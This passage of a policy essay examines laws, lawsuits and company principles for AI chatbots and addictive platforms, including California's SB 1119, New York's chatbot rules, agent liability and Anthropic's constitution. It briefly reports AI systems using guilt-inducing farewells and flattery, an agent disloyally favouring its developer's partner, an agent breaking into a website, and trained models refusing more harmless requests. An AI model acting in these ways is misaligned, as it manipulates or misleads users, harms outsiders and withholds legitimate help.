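Three hours is also a long time between reminders. If the late-night user starts at ten, the first reminder comes at one in the morning, two hours after she meant to stop, and she is in bed before the next one at four. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day, so most would rarely have seen such a reminder. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft that proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use of human-like AI services.

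OpenAI introduced its own reminders in August 2025. During a long session, ChatGPT displays a message suggesting a break, which the user can dismiss. This may help someone who has lost track of time, but the woman typing at three in the morning already knows how late it is. In the experiment with phone apps, most people could not immediately override the limits that cut use by 22 minutes a day. An adult can ignore a reminder, which respects her freedom but also makes the reminder weak.

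An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against emotional manipulation that maximises engagement, according to a 2025 analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators dropped this requirement from the final law, so an app could comply and still try to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

### Limits on how children use chatbots

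In 2025, Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. He wrote that he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology, in a message reproduced in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. In September 2026, he signed a replacement, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companion chatbots, from July 2027, to limit anyone under 18 by default to one hour a session and two hours a day, and to turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, so they apply even if the child sees no reason for them, which avoids the main weakness of commitment devices. If the late-night user were 16 and began at ten, her session would end at eleven, but she could then open a competitor's app, because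 the daily limit covers only chatbots from the same company.

The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child or using excessive flattery. This goes further than the clause that legislators dropped from SB 243. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or help the child reach a crisis line directly. It does not have to alert the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. This exception also matters for privacy, because some children have good reasons to hide things from their parents.

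SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for children, including the three-hour break reminder. The bill sets no start date for the deletion, so under California's usual schedule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the new limits do. During those months, California may require neither a break reminder nor a time limit.

Protecting children also affects adults, because a company has to find out who is a child. SB 1119 lets companies skip age checks if they give every user the child protections, but they must then keep the time limits for anyone they do not know to be an adult. An adult who chats happily for two hours may have to accept a limit she does not need or give up some privacy to remove it. She is like B in the two-person example, who makes no mistake but is made worse off by the correction of A's mistake.

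Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) in October 2026. From January 2027, it prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, including flattery, emotional appeals, claims to have a relationship with the user, and using personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. It sets no time limits. Companies can offer these features to adults only after checking their age, and they cannot rely on the user's word. They must offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. They must delete the information straight after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

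Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, considers several of the list's categories broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. The law bars outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even if the user asks for them. Read literally, this could cover a chatbot that tells a student which of two opening paragraphs it prefers.

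The Business Council, an employers' group, argued in its opposition memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that the bill would effectively shut minors out of useful tools, including educational ones. The law exempts research and technical assistants, but only if they cannot discuss anything else. A company with a general-purpose chatbot might well find it cheaper to exclude children than to work out what counts as flattery. California's wording prohibits praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which leaves more room for deserved encouragement, but a court will still have to judge what is proportionate.

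### Addictive feeds

Another new California law, AB 1709, requires social media companies to either stop offering features such as endless scrolling and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is due to take effect in January 2027, according to the Long Beach Post.

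Two digital privacy groups disagree about whether California's A.B. 1709 amounts to a ban. In *A.B. 1709* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it works as a ban and cuts young people off from essential information. EFF added in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (Deeplinks, 2026) that the bill threatens the privacy and free speech of all Californians. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praised legislators for turning what had begun as a complete ban into a design rule that keeps young people's access.

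Which group is right depends largely on how companies respond. Suppose a platform would still earn $30 million a year from Californians under 16 without the banned features. If a separate version for them costs $10 million a year to run, the platform will build it and children will keep their access. If it costs $40 million, the platform will exclude them. The law is therefore more likely to act as a ban on children using small platforms, which have fewer young users to spread the cost across.

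Excluding a whole age group has one advantage over individual limits. The American students who wanted TikTok to disappear were mostly unwilling to quit on their own because they feared missing out. A rule that covers everyone under 16 removes a user's peers at the same time, so it can address the harm that users do to each other as well as the harm they do to themselves. But this works only if they do not all move to another app, and it also takes the platform away from those who valued it.

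Australia bans under-16s from major social media platforms. Landes reports 4.7 million deleted accounts in *California Moves to Block Kids Under 16 From Social Media Apps*. The deletions are evidence that platforms complied, but they don't show whether children are better off, and some of those children may have opened new accounts with false ages.

The European Union's Digital Services Act can protect adults from addictive design too. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for a breach. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act through features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. The act gives companies some freedom to find the cheapest way to reduce a harm, which a list of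 banned features would not. It also requires regulators to judge how much use is too much, and Whitman's doubts about whether officials can know this apply more strongly to adults than to children.

### Making companies pay for harm to users

American courts have begun to hold social media companies liable for addiction. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, in favour of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the jury found the companies liable for harming her by designing their services to be addictive. The judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

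This lawsuit is an unusually direct attempt to make companies pay for an internality. The usual defence, that the user accepted the risk, was weaker here because the plaintiff started using the product as a child and blamed its design. Blaming the design also matters because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Someone who sues a platform because its design kept them scrolling may therefore have a better chance of winning than someone who sues it because a user defamed them.

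One verdict does not tell a company how much to spend on preventing harm. Its expected payment for each person it harms is

expected payment = p × D

where p is the share of harmed users who win a case and D is what each of them receives. If one in a thousand wins $6 million, the company pays an average of $6,000 per harmed user. This is enough of an incentive if the average harm is $6,000 or less, but too little if it is greater. For harms such as lost sleep, p will be close to zero, because few people would hire a lawyer over a bad week at work.

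Settlements can reach far more people. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay American states up to $18 billion over claims that its products harm children. It also agreed to design changes similar to those in AB 1709, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). These changes could benefit users who never sued, and they act before the harm occurs.

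Chatbot companies face similar claims. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy describes the lawsuit as a case about hurting children and deceiving adults. Consumer protection law is a natural remedy for harm to users, but it offers little to the falsely accused neighbour, who was not a customer.

The new chatbot laws also set penalties, and the unit in which they charge makes a great difference.

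| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | $15,000 a day | The attorney general |
| New York, 2026 | $25,000 per violation | The attorney general |
| California SB 1119 | $5,000 per affected child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional | Public prosecutors; children can sue separately for actual harm |

Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* gives a maximum penalty of $15,000 a day, which is 1.5 cents per user for an app with a million users and $15 per user for an app with a thousand. Unlike a corrective tax, this penalty does not rise with the total harm. California's penalty is much closer to a corrective tax because it grows with the number of children affected, so a company whose negligence affected 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. New York's 2026 law does not define whether a violation is a reply, a conversation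 or a feature, so the most a company could owe might be trivial or enormous.

The same New York law allows a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. This could matter more than the fine, because a company that trained a model on approval signals unlawfully obtained from children could lose the model as well as some of the profit.

SB 1119 leaves smaller harms largely to prosecutors. A child can sue over financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000, and over emotional harm only if the distress is serious. The law also exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its independent audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers many makers of companion apps, the kind of product in which De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells.

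### Sexual images of real people

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is the main American federal remedy for the person in a faked image. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. That person doesn't need a contract with the platform, and the user's satisfaction with the image makes no difference.

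The removal rule covers only published images, not those a user makes and keeps private, and the victim has to find the image first. People can copy an image many times in 48 hours. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate implies that Grok generated roughly 190 sexualised images a minute.

Free-speech groups have objected that people could use false complaints to remove lawful material. The worry has some basis, because a platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but loses little by removing a lawful one. The risk is greatest for journalism or political satire, where a hurried moderator might not recognise the context. Most sexual fakes of private individuals contain little worthwhile speech.

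Banning the tools can prevent an image from being made. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to create or supply apps that digitally undress people. Under the theory, a ban should single out a harmful use, so an app with no other purpose is an easy case. A general image editor has many harmless uses, so lawmakers would do better to require its maker to block particular requests, as xAI eventually said it would do with Grok.

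Even a good rule will miss some users. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that malicious users can obtain models without safety training and run them on their own machines. Doing so takes some technical skill and suitable hardware, so restrictions on popular products should still prevent many casual abuses.

SB 1119 contains a small rule of this kind. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from creating a sexual deepfake of anyone, but only when the user is a child. The law lets "a child" who suffers actual harm from a violation sue, and it doesn't say that the child must be the one who used the chatbot. So a classmate shown in the deepfake might be able to sue, but an adult teacher could not.

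### Harm done by agents

The law has long had rules for agents, who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An agent may do what the principal asked and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent with permission to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own and cannot fear a penalty, so a court has to find a person or company to pay instead.

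In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. There was little doubt about who should pay, because the airline ran the chatbot and sold the passenger his ticket. Responsibility is harder to assign if a user's agent damages a stranger's website, since the user, the company that runs the agent and the developer of the model may all blame each other.

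Incentives are a reason to divide the cost of harm according to who could have prevented it. A user who tells an agent to break into a website should be liable for the result. A user who asked only for health statistics had no reason to expect a break-in, so charging her would do little to prevent another. The company can test the agent and limit its access, and it can spread the cost of doing so over many users.

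Riedl and Desai argue that developers have neglected two other parts of agency law, one of which is loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for under $500, and her agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another. If the agent picks the $450 offer because its developer has a deal with that seller, she loses $25 without knowing it. A duty of loyalty would forbid this, but it would not protect outsiders. A perfectly loyal agent could still drive a harder bargain with a seller or send volunteers large numbers of worthless reports.

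Disclosure is more useful to people outside the arrangement. Agency law encourages agents to reveal whom they represent, so that the other side can decide whether to deal with them and knows whom to hold responsible. A similar rule for AI agents would help a seller who received a fraudulent order. It would do less for victims who do not know anything has happened, like the Australian government in the 84 days before OpenAI told it about the Medicare break-in.

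### Agents that use other people's data

An agent can also affect outsiders when it works inside its user's accounts. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether someone who may read messages or buy things through an account should be free to have software do it for her. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated agent use privileges she already has. She must be able to withdraw this authority at any time, and the agent cannot do anything she could not do herself.

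Zhang and Xu compare three ways of allocating control. If the platform decides, it can protect its systems and its other users, but it can also block agents that threaten its business. Suppose a user and an agent company spend 4 to set up an automated service worth 10 to them. Once they have spent the money, the platform can threaten to block the service unless they pay it 7. They would accept, because the remaining 3 is better than nothing, but they would be 1 worse off than if they had never started. If they expect this, they will not set up the service.

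If the user decides, the platform cannot make this threat, but outsiders lose some protection. Suppose a safeguard would cost the agent company 3 and prevent 10 of expected harm, only 2 of which would fall on the company. The company will not install it, even though it would prevent more harm than it costs.

Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. If an agent meets set standards for security, record-keeping and limited use of data, the platform cannot refuse it access merely because it is automated. If access is worth 5 to the company, the company now has 7 to gain from a safeguard that costs 3. Zhang and Xu tested the idea with simulations they describe as illustrative, so the results show how certification could work but not how large its benefits would be.

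Certification is weakest when the account contains information from other people. A user who asks her agent to summarise a group chat can consent to it reading her own messages, but her friends wrote theirs to her, not to the agent's company. Zhang and Xu would not protect an agent that exposes other people's data beyond the task the user authorised. This limits the damage, but the agent may still read the friends' messages because the task requires it. A friend who had described a medical problem might object even if the agent kept no record of it.

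Platforms could let members of a chat mark it as closed to agents. This would give people other than the agent's user a choice, which the user's consent cannot do. But a platform could also encourage this setting to keep out a competitor. Zhang and Xu note that the same technical restriction can protect people and exclude rivals.

### Company principles

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It treats harm to the user differently from harm to others, much as Mill would. Claude is meant to give weight to the interests of people outside the conversation, whatever the user wants. When a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

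But in the constitution, Anthropic does not treat everything users choose as good for them. It also wants Claude to avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, which is close to a standard based on considered preferences. This would allow Claude to keep talking to someone who has knowingly chosen a late night, and would discourage it from using guilt to keep someone who wants to leave. But Claude often cannot tell these users apart, just as it often cannot tell whether an accusation against a neighbour is true.

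There is some evidence that training on such principles can protect outsiders. In *Constitutional adapters*, models trained on text derived from the constitution almost stopped leaking embarrassing information in simulated office tasks, although the versions with the strongest defences also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. The models were much smaller than Claude, and researchers invented the test situations. The large study of Claude conversations covered a week in December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, so repeating it could help show whether the new principles made a difference in ordinary use.

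OpenAI's published model specification addresses similar topics but puts more emphasis on whose instructions take priority. Developers and users can change its default rules but not certain prohibitions, such as the one on sexual content involving minors. The specification also includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI had published this instruction before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but a change in the training signal still made the model more flattering.

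Companies can also rewrite their own rules, and they have a reason to do so if the rules drive users away. A law that also binds competitors weakens that reason, which may partly explain why OpenAI supported SB 1119. Lecher quotes the company as saying that the bill "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools."

### Rules that help both groups

The theory predicts that a remedy for one harm will usually do nothing for the other, and most of these rules fit the prediction.

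| Rule | Help for a dependent user | Help for a person in a faked sexual image |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Notices, and break reminders for under-18s | Some, if the person who asks for the image is under 18 |
| New York's 2025 law | Notices at the start and every three hours | None |
| SB 1119 | Time limits, for under-18s | Some, if the person who asks for the image is under 18 |
| New York's 2026 law | No flattery or simulated relationship, for under-18s | Some, if the person who asks for the image is under 18 |
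| AB 1709 | No endless scrolling or autoplay, for under-16s | None |
| Addiction verdict and settlement | Compensation for some, design changes for more | None |
| Take It Down Act | None | Removal and prosecution, after publication |
| Bans on undressing apps | None | Fewer images |

The restrictions on flattery are a partial exception. If a user has quarrelled with a friend, a less flattering chatbot could help the friend as well as the user. California's law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others. This would cover a chatbot that urged a teenager to humiliate a classmate, but probably not one that only drafted a humiliating message at the teenager's request. Neither this requirement nor the restrictions on flattery apply when the user is an adult.

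Nobody has good evidence yet that any of the chatbot laws has reduced either harm. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but a higher number could mean that more users are in danger or that companies have got better at noticing them. Measuring users' sleep, regret and time spent with friends before and after the rules take effect would be more informative.

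The age limits will make such studies easier. AB 1709 covers people who are nearly 16 but not those who have just turned 16, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If the younger group slept better than the older group once the law took effect, the law would be a likely reason. But the comparison could miss some of the benefit, because a 16-year-old whose younger friends have left a platform may also feel less need to use it.
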